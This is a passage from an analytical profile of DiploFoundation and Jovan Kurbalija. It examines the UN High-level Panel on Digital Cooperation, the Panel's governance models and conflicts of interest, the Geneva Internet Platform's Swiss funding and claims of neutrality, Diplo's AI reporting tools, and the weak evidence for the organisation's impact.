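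The published text is the Panel's, however, and does not show who wrote which part. According to one passage, digital technologies affect the UN's work by changing its environment, providing new tools and creating new policy issues. These are the three headings of Kurbalija's 1996 framework. He or a colleague who knew his work may have supplied them.

### *The Age of Digital Interdependence*

The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019) contains eleven recommendations in five groups. The clearest target, in the economic group, is for every adult to have affordable access by 2030 to digital networks and the financial and health services that run on them. The Panel also wanted a platform for sharing "digital public goods" such as open software and data, policies to include women and marginalised groups, and agreed ways to measure progress.

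To build expertise, the report proposed regional and global help desks that would advise governments, companies and civil society on digital issues. On human rights, it asked Guterres to review how existing treaties apply to new technologies, and called on social media companies to work with governments and rights experts on abuses. On security, it suggested a global commitment to support the rules of state behaviour that UN groups had already negotiated. Its last recommendations, on cooperation itself, asked Guterres to consult widely on new arrangements, with the aim of a second global commitment on the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020.

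The recommendation on autonomous systems comes under human rights. Legal systems assume that decisions can be traced back to a person, and the Panel feared that people could escape responsibility for what their machines did. It did not settle whether liability should fall on a system's developers, those who chose its training data or those who put it to use. It recommended designing these systems so that people can explain the systems' decisions and remain accountable for their use, with audits and certification to check AI against engineering and ethical standards. People whose rights or opportunities are at stake should have a real chance to appeal. The Panel added that "Life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines" and backed Guterres's call for a ban on weapons that kill without human involvement. If either executive director influenced this passage, it was more likely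 Gill, given his earlier work.

Audits and certification go further than the liability rules Kurbalija mostly relies on in his later articles. The demand for explanation is weaker, because the Panel assumed that developers could choose to build systems people understand. The developers of today's most capable models cannot reliably say why a model gave a particular answer. The recommendation would therefore rule those models out if read strictly, while any plausible account of what they did would satisfy it if read loosely.

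### Three models for cooperation

The Panel devoted its last main chapter to how countries, companies and civil society might organise their cooperation, and offered three designs.

"Internet Governance Forum Plus" would keep the existing forum and add a Cooperation Accelerator to bring together groups working on the same issue, a Policy Incubator to develop proposals where rules were missing, and an observatory and help desk to answer requests for advice. A trust fund would pay for the forum, whose secretariat would be linked to the Secretary-General's office.

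The "distributed co-governance architecture" is inspired by the voluntary networks in which engineers agree on internet standards. Anyone concerned with a problem could form a network, design a norm and publish it, and governments could then turn it into law. Permanent platforms would support these temporary networks, and a loose "network of networks" would keep them from working against each other.

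The "digital commons architecture" draws on the treatment of the sea and outer space as shared resources. A UN agency, an industry group or another organisation would lead the work on each subject and report to an annual meeting, which would issue guidance. A small UN secretariat would coordinate this work.

Suppose a group of countries wanted common rules for AI in hospitals. Under the first design, they could ask the Policy Incubator, which would check whether existing rules were enough and, if not, gather interested parties to draft a proposal. Under the distributed design, hospitals, developers and regulators could start their own network without asking anyone. Under the commons design, the World Health Organization might lead a track in which hospitals tested the technology and shared what they learned. None of the three designs could make a government or a company comply.

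### Objections

Ma's position is hard to defend because he was running one of the world's largest internet companies while co-chairing an inquiry into how the world should govern the industry. In its report, the Panel praised Alipay for lending to small online merchants and Taobao for the many women and disabled people who sell there, without mentioning in those passages that both services began as Alibaba businesses. The Panel also wrote that e-commerce platforms can "level the playing field" if they serve small traders instead of competing with them, which is a fair description of Alibaba's own business model.

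The Panel answered such doubts by saying that its members had approached the task "as equal citizens of a digitalising world" and had consulted as broadly as time allowed. They may have done so, but that does not remove the conflict of interest. Without executives, the Panel would have known less about the companies it discussed, but it did not need one as chair.

The Panel counted more than a thousand existing mechanisms for digital cooperation and complained that small countries could not find their way among them, yet two of its three designs would have added more. Some members preferred to strengthen existing agencies, and the Panel admits that its members did not agree on the "shape, function and operations" of the models. It presented them as starting points for consultation. This was reasonable for 20 people with nine months, but it left the hardest question to others, much as the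 working group had done with its four models in 2005.

The consultation took place, partly in the Internet Governance Forum, whose weaknesses the Panel had described. The forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General’s High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* lists comments from the British, Danish, German and Swiss governments, business groups, the Internet Society and the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society organisations. The forum discussed the subject again at its 2019 and 2020 meetings. None of the three designs was set up as the Panel had proposed. IGF Plus has come closest, because the forum gained a high-level leadership panel in 2022 and the General Assembly made the forum permanent in December 2025.

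### From the Panel to the Global Digital Compact

Guterres based his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, presented in June 2020, on the Panel's report, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. The Roadmap's subtitle, which refers to implementing the Panel's recommendations, confirms this. The report's connection with the Global Digital Compact is less direct. Cassis called the recommendations a milestone on the way to the Compact, but four years of consultation and negotiation between governments came between the Roadmap and the Compact.

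The UN's newest bodies on AI came more directly from the AI advisory body that Guterres announced in the Roadmap and created in October 2023. That body recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue, and governments committed to both in the Compact. Neither is among the High-level Panel's eleven recommendations.

The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals, as the members of the Working Group on Internet Governance did. Each year it is to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments and other interested parties. The Assembly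 scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Like the Internet Governance Forum, the Dialogue cannot make binding rules.

Kurbalija returned to Diplo in 2019, while Gill stayed closer to this work. The High-level Panel had noted that Guterres might appoint a technology envoy, and by November 2022 Gill held that post. As envoy, he supported both the advisory body and the preparation of the Compact.

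## Running DiploFoundation and the Geneva Internet Platform

Apart from his leave for the High-level Panel, Kurbalija has directed Diplo since it became a foundation. According to DiploFoundation's annual report for 2024, he answers to a board of seven that includes representatives of the founding governments and partner institutions. He is also one of the seven, serving as the board's secretary.

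Bernardino Regazzoni, a former Swiss ambassador, chairs the board. Its members include André Xuereb, Malta's ambassador for digital affairs, and Victor Camilleri, a former Maltese official who represented the country at the UN. The other three are a lecturer from the University of Malta, a South African ambassador and Markus Kummer, a former director of ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names. Kummer is also a senior fellow of Diplo, and Xuereb is on its list of lecturers, so two of the six people who oversee Kurbalija also work with his organisation. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, and it brings knowledge of the subject to the board, but it also makes outside scrutiny of Diplo's results more important.

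### Money and size

Diplo took in €3,146,703 in 2024, about 10 per cent more than the year before, and ended the year with a surplus of €96,409. This is a modest income for an organisation with offices in Malta, Geneva, Belgrade and Washington. Diplo counts 51 "staff and associates" but does not separate its employees from people who work for it occasionally.

The published accounts give income as a single figure, without a breakdown by funder. Swiss bodies appear most often in the project descriptions. The foreign ministry, the Federal Office of Communications and the canton of Geneva support the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), and the Swiss development agency has a separate multi-year arrangement with Diplo. Malta pays for scholarships and helps maintain the online classroom. The European Union co-funds a four-year project, begun in January 2024, to help civil society organisations take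 part in internet governance. The Ford Foundation and the German development agency GIZ support other work. Diplo also runs courses for the diplomatic academies of richer states such as Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates.

In 2024 Diplo ran 30 certificate courses on subjects from diplomatic law to cybersecurity. Four of the 26 titles ran twice. By the end of the year Diplo had over 7,850 alumni in 208 countries and territories.

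Diplo's *From classrooms to workflows*, a review of its teaching in 2025, reports 640 participants in 26 online courses, 64 per cent of them from developing and least developed countries. Another 225 people attended training that Diplo designed for particular institutions. The review puts the completion rate for the online courses at 92 per cent, which would mean almost 590 people finished one. Yet the alumni network grew by only about 350, to just over 8,200, probably because some students had studied with Diplo before or were counted more than once for taking several courses. The completion rate may partly reflect course length, since Diplo began cutting its eight-week courses to four weeks in 2025, and shorter courses are easier to finish.

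### Why Switzerland wanted a platform

Switzerland's foreign ministry and communications office started the Geneva Internet Platform in 2014 to strengthen Geneva's role as a digital hub, according to the platform's *Where Technology Meets Humanity*. A project database at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, dates the decision to create the platform to January and the official launch to April. It also lists the University of Geneva, the security research centre DCAF and the board of the federal institutes of technology as members of the steering committee.

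The Swiss Federal Council's *Message concernant les mesures à mettre en œuvre pour renforcer le rôle* (2019), which asked parliament for money to keep international organisations in the country, shows the wider motive. Other cities compete to host these organisations, and Geneva is expensive. Under a 2013 strategy, the government therefore helped to set up about ten "platforms", on subjects from global health to disarmament, so that the city's diplomats, officials, academics and companies would work together more. The GIP is the platform for the internet. The policy is economic as well as diplomatic, since the international sector produces about 11 per cent of the canton's output, by the government's figures.

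Diplo operates the GIP for the Swiss authorities and supplies its experts, technology and administration. The GIP's purposes include helping small and developing countries take part in digital negotiations in Geneva, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva Internet Platform*, and this is a goal of both Switzerland and Diplo.

The most direct help for small missions, whose diplomats often cover many other subjects, is the Tech Attachés Circle, a group for diplomats who follow technology. It met eight times in 2024, including meetings in April to explain the first draft of the Global Digital Compact, in July to give an update, and in October to discuss what the adopted text meant for Geneva. The GIP held more than 60 briefings and consultations that year in all. With American support, Diplo also ran sessions until June 2024 in which engineers explained cryptography, quantum computing and satellites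 to diplomats from small and developing countries.

Between meetings, the same diplomat can use the Digital Watch observatory, the GIP's website on digital policy. Its editors published more than 3,000 updates in 2024 and follow over 50 topics, which they sort into the seven baskets of Kurbalija's textbook. They keep a page on each major negotiation and publish a monthly newsletter in English and French. A small mission may find a reliable summary of last month's events in five organisations more useful than another course.

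### A neutral forum with a Swiss budget

The Geneva Internet Platform describes itself as a neutral space that "the majority of global actors" recognise as a place for different views, but it cites no source for this.

*Internet Governance in International Geneva* (Kende, 2020) offers some outside support, giving the GIP a "central location" in the city's internet governance work and crediting it with bringing institutions together. Kende also wrote that participants value a host government that does not strongly advocate its own policies in the forums it pays for, which amounts to the Swiss answer on neutrality. He was an economist who had worked for the Internet Society and the American communications regulator, and he knew the field well. But he wrote the study for the Fondation pour Genève, whose mission is to increase the influence of International Geneva, and he interviewed and surveyed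 the city's institutions without testing what the GIP had achieved.

Diplo's choice of partners is better evidence. In the first half of 2024 it ran its technology sessions with the American mission, and in July it taught 22 students from the Beijing Institute of Technology, who practised negotiating the Global Digital Compact. Few organisations in this field work comfortably with both countries. Switzerland's restraint probably helps, because Chinese and American delegates have little reason to fear that the Swiss will use a briefing on data flows to win an argument.

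But Switzerland has a strong interest in where negotiations take place. According to Digital Watch's *The Swiss Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021–2024*, the country's strategy aims to promote Swiss values and interests and includes the GIP among its initiatives. Cassis gave the GIP a "crucial role" in strengthening Geneva's position. In its 2024 report, Diplo calls the GIP a "trusted and neutral space" and, in the next paragraph, openly claims that it contributes directly to Switzerland's foreign policy goals. Both statements can be true if the GIP is neutral between governments that disagree about encryption, but they conflict when the disagreement is over whether a new UN body should sit in Geneva or New York.

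Kende reported that, by one of the GIP's measures, institutions in Geneva address 50 per cent of the digital policy issues it has mapped. In the same study, a member of the canton's government turned this into over 50 per cent of the world's discussions and negotiations on internet governance. The Swiss Federal Council's *Message concernant les mesures à mettre en œuvre pour renforcer le rôle* (2025), citing the GIP's 2023 atlas of Geneva, then told parliament that half of global digital policy is negotiated there. These claims differ because an issue such as data protection can come up in Geneva while the rules that matter are made in Brussels or Washington. The government funds the GIP, the GIP produces a figure that flatters Geneva, and the government uses that figure to ask for more money for Geneva. The figure became less reliable at each step, though nobody need have acted in bad faith.

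Diplo's training for small states also serves Switzerland, the host state. In 2019 the Federal Council said it supported Diplo's capacity development programme to make governments aware of the importance of defending their interests in Geneva. It wanted every UN member to have a mission there, partly because universal representation helps the city compete with New York. A small island state may well benefit from such a mission, but it might do better to send its one spare diplomat to Brussels or Nairobi, and a Swiss-funded organisation is not the obvious place to seek advice on that choice.

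Praise from the funders should not count for much either. Genève internationale's *2026 Geneva Engage Awards Ceremony* (2026), the text of a speech given on behalf of the canton, calls Diplo's work through the GIP essential and its spaces neutral. Digital Watch's *The Geneva Engage Awards ceremony session* (2026) identifies the speaker as Nathalie Fontanet, a member of the cantonal government, and the event's hosts as Diplo and the GIP. Fontanet also regretted that only 1.84 per cent of the links on Geneva-based websites lead to other Geneva-based websites. That figure is not encouraging twelve years after the GIP began trying to connect these institutions, though links are a crude measure of cooperation.

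The GIP's dependence on Switzerland may soon become a practical problem. In 2019 the Swiss government planned 5.4 million francs for all the platforms together for 2023. For 2026 to 2029 it requested 2.6 million a year, although it now funds some of the scientific bodies from another budget. It wants the bodies it supports in this field, apparently including the GIP, to raise more of their own money. It will review its contribution in 2027 and has yet to confirm the funds for 2028 and 2029. More funders would make the GIP less dependent on Switzerland, but they would have interests of their own, particularly if they were technology companies.

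### The turn to AI

Diplo was working on AI before chatbots became popular. At the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin in 2019, it launched humAInism, a project on the ethics and governance of AI that also aimed to explain how the technology works, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *DiploFoundation*. Kende describes an ambition to use AI to help draft a social contract for the AI era. Since 2023 Kurbalija has taken a more practical approach, making AI part of Diplo's daily work.

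Conference reporting is the most visible example. Software transcribes speeches during a meeting and summarises them, and people then check the result. According to Digital Watch's *DiploFoundation*, Diplo used the system at a special session of the UN Security Council and tested it at larger events, including the General Assembly and the Internet Governance Forum in 2023. Readers get a searchable transcript, each speaker's main points and a summary by theme. At one UN trade conference Diplo produced more than 120 session reports, far more than a small team could have written by hand in that time. Such reports are useful to small missions that have too few diplomats to cover meetings held at the same time.

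The checking is not always thorough. Digital Watch's *AI and Digital Developments Forecast for 2026*, a report in this format on one of Diplo's own webinars, lists the moderator as "Su Sonia", omitting her surname, although she is on Diplo's staff list. It also lists two other colleagues under "Additional speakers", with a note that neither spoke. These errors are trivial for a webinar, but in a negotiation it often matters most who said what, and a diplomat who relied on such a report without checking the transcript could embarrass a government.

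Diplo also builds assistants that answer questions about policy. A researcher collects documents, such as treaties and official statements, and connects them to another company's language model. When a user asks a question, the system finds relevant passages and the model writes an answer from them, so the user can check the sources. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces fabricated information but does not eliminate it. It also leaves Diplo dependent on an outside model, which is in tension with Kurbalija's argument that institutions should own and control their AI.

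He calls the approach "cognitive proximity", which he defines in the 2024 report as "the intentional blending of human insight and machine capabilities". He says it now shapes Diplo's curriculum, research and public services. The principle is too loose to rule much out, since almost any office where people edit a chatbot's drafts could claim to follow it. A useful version would specify which judgements a person must make and how much time they have to make them.

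In 2024 Diplo also opened the AI Campus, a group of courses on AI technology and its uses, governance and philosophy. The same year it began the AI Apprenticeship, in which participants learn by building their own AI application with a coach. The course follows the Swiss tradition of training on the job. Three groups took it in 2025, including one from international organisations in Geneva. Diplo also advised the Polish Diplomatic Academy on adopting AI and taught EU staff in Geneva to use it in their daily work.

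According to Digital Watch's summary of the interview, Kurbalija told Léman Bleu that Diplo once taught diplomats to understand the internet and now helps them negotiate on AI. Diplo is moving in that direction, but only four of its 26 course titles in 2024 mentioned AI, and most of the rest would have been familiar to a student ten years earlier. That is probably wise, because advice on writing prompts dates within months, while diplomatic immunity and the rules of a UN committee change slowly. By 2026 Diplo was presenting its DiploAI tools as a main part of its work, alongside its courses and research, in ITU's *DiploFoundation & Geneva Internet Platform*, a profile for that year's forum on the information society.

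### Evidence of effect

Nearly all the figures for Diplo's work come from Diplo itself, and they contain mistakes. The 2024 report gives a 57 per cent rise in users for both of its main websites. That is correct for diplomacy.edu, but dig.watch went from 451,213 users to 798,000, a rise of 77 per cent, so someone seems to have copied the caption from one table to the other. The error understates Diplo's growth, which suggests carelessness rather than exaggeration. The section on Maltese scholarships similarly describes money from 2022 and students from 2023, although the report covers 2024.

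Even correct figures would only measure reach. Diplo attributes part of the growth in visitors to better placement in search engines, and a visitor who arrives that way may read one paragraph and leave. Likewise, a certificate proves that an official finished a course, but not that the official's country then negotiated any better.

The best indirect evidence that Diplo's courses are useful comes from Mexico. Its foreign ministry has sent more than 800 diplomats to them since 2004, including 72 in 2024, and renewed the agreement that December. The ministry can see how its diplomats work when they return, and it probably would not have continued for twenty years if it thought the training was useless. But Mexico is a large country with its own diplomatic academy, so its continued participation is weak evidence of what the courses do for Tonga or Botswana.

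Diplo's cyber diplomacy training for African governments would be a good subject for a proper evaluation. In 2024 it taught 30 diplomats in Addis Ababa, then brought 22 from ten West African countries to Accra to rehearse a UN negotiation on the security of digital technology. In December it briefed African delegates in New York during the actual negotiation. Diplo reports stronger capacities and "significant interest" but gives no measure of either. An evaluator could count how often those countries spoke in the negotiation before and after the training, check whether any of their wording entered the text, and compare them with neighbours that sent nobody. The comparison would be imperfect, since governments that accept training are probably already paying attention, but it would be much more informative than attendance figures.

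The Swiss government has not asked this question in its own reviews. In 2019 it declared the platforms a success, based on criteria such as their expertise, their neutrality, attendance at their events and the visibility they gave Geneva. For the GIP it cited Kurbalija's appointment to the High-level Panel's secretariat, which is evidence of his reputation but not of any benefit to small states. Federal auditors had found in 2018 that the government was spending its host-state money properly, but they asked for more precise indicators of effectiveness. The criteria in the 2025 request, which include the number of organisations, conferences and national missions in Switzerland, all measure how Geneva is doing.

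The foreign ministry does pay for independent evaluations of other organisations. In June 2026 it received *External Evaluation of the Geneva Centres, Switzerland 2024-2027* (Bolger, Chounet-Cambas and Watkins, 2026), which covers three foundations that the government supports as part of its peace policy. No comparable study of the GIP or of Diplo's courses appears to be public. The government's 2027 review would be a good time for one.
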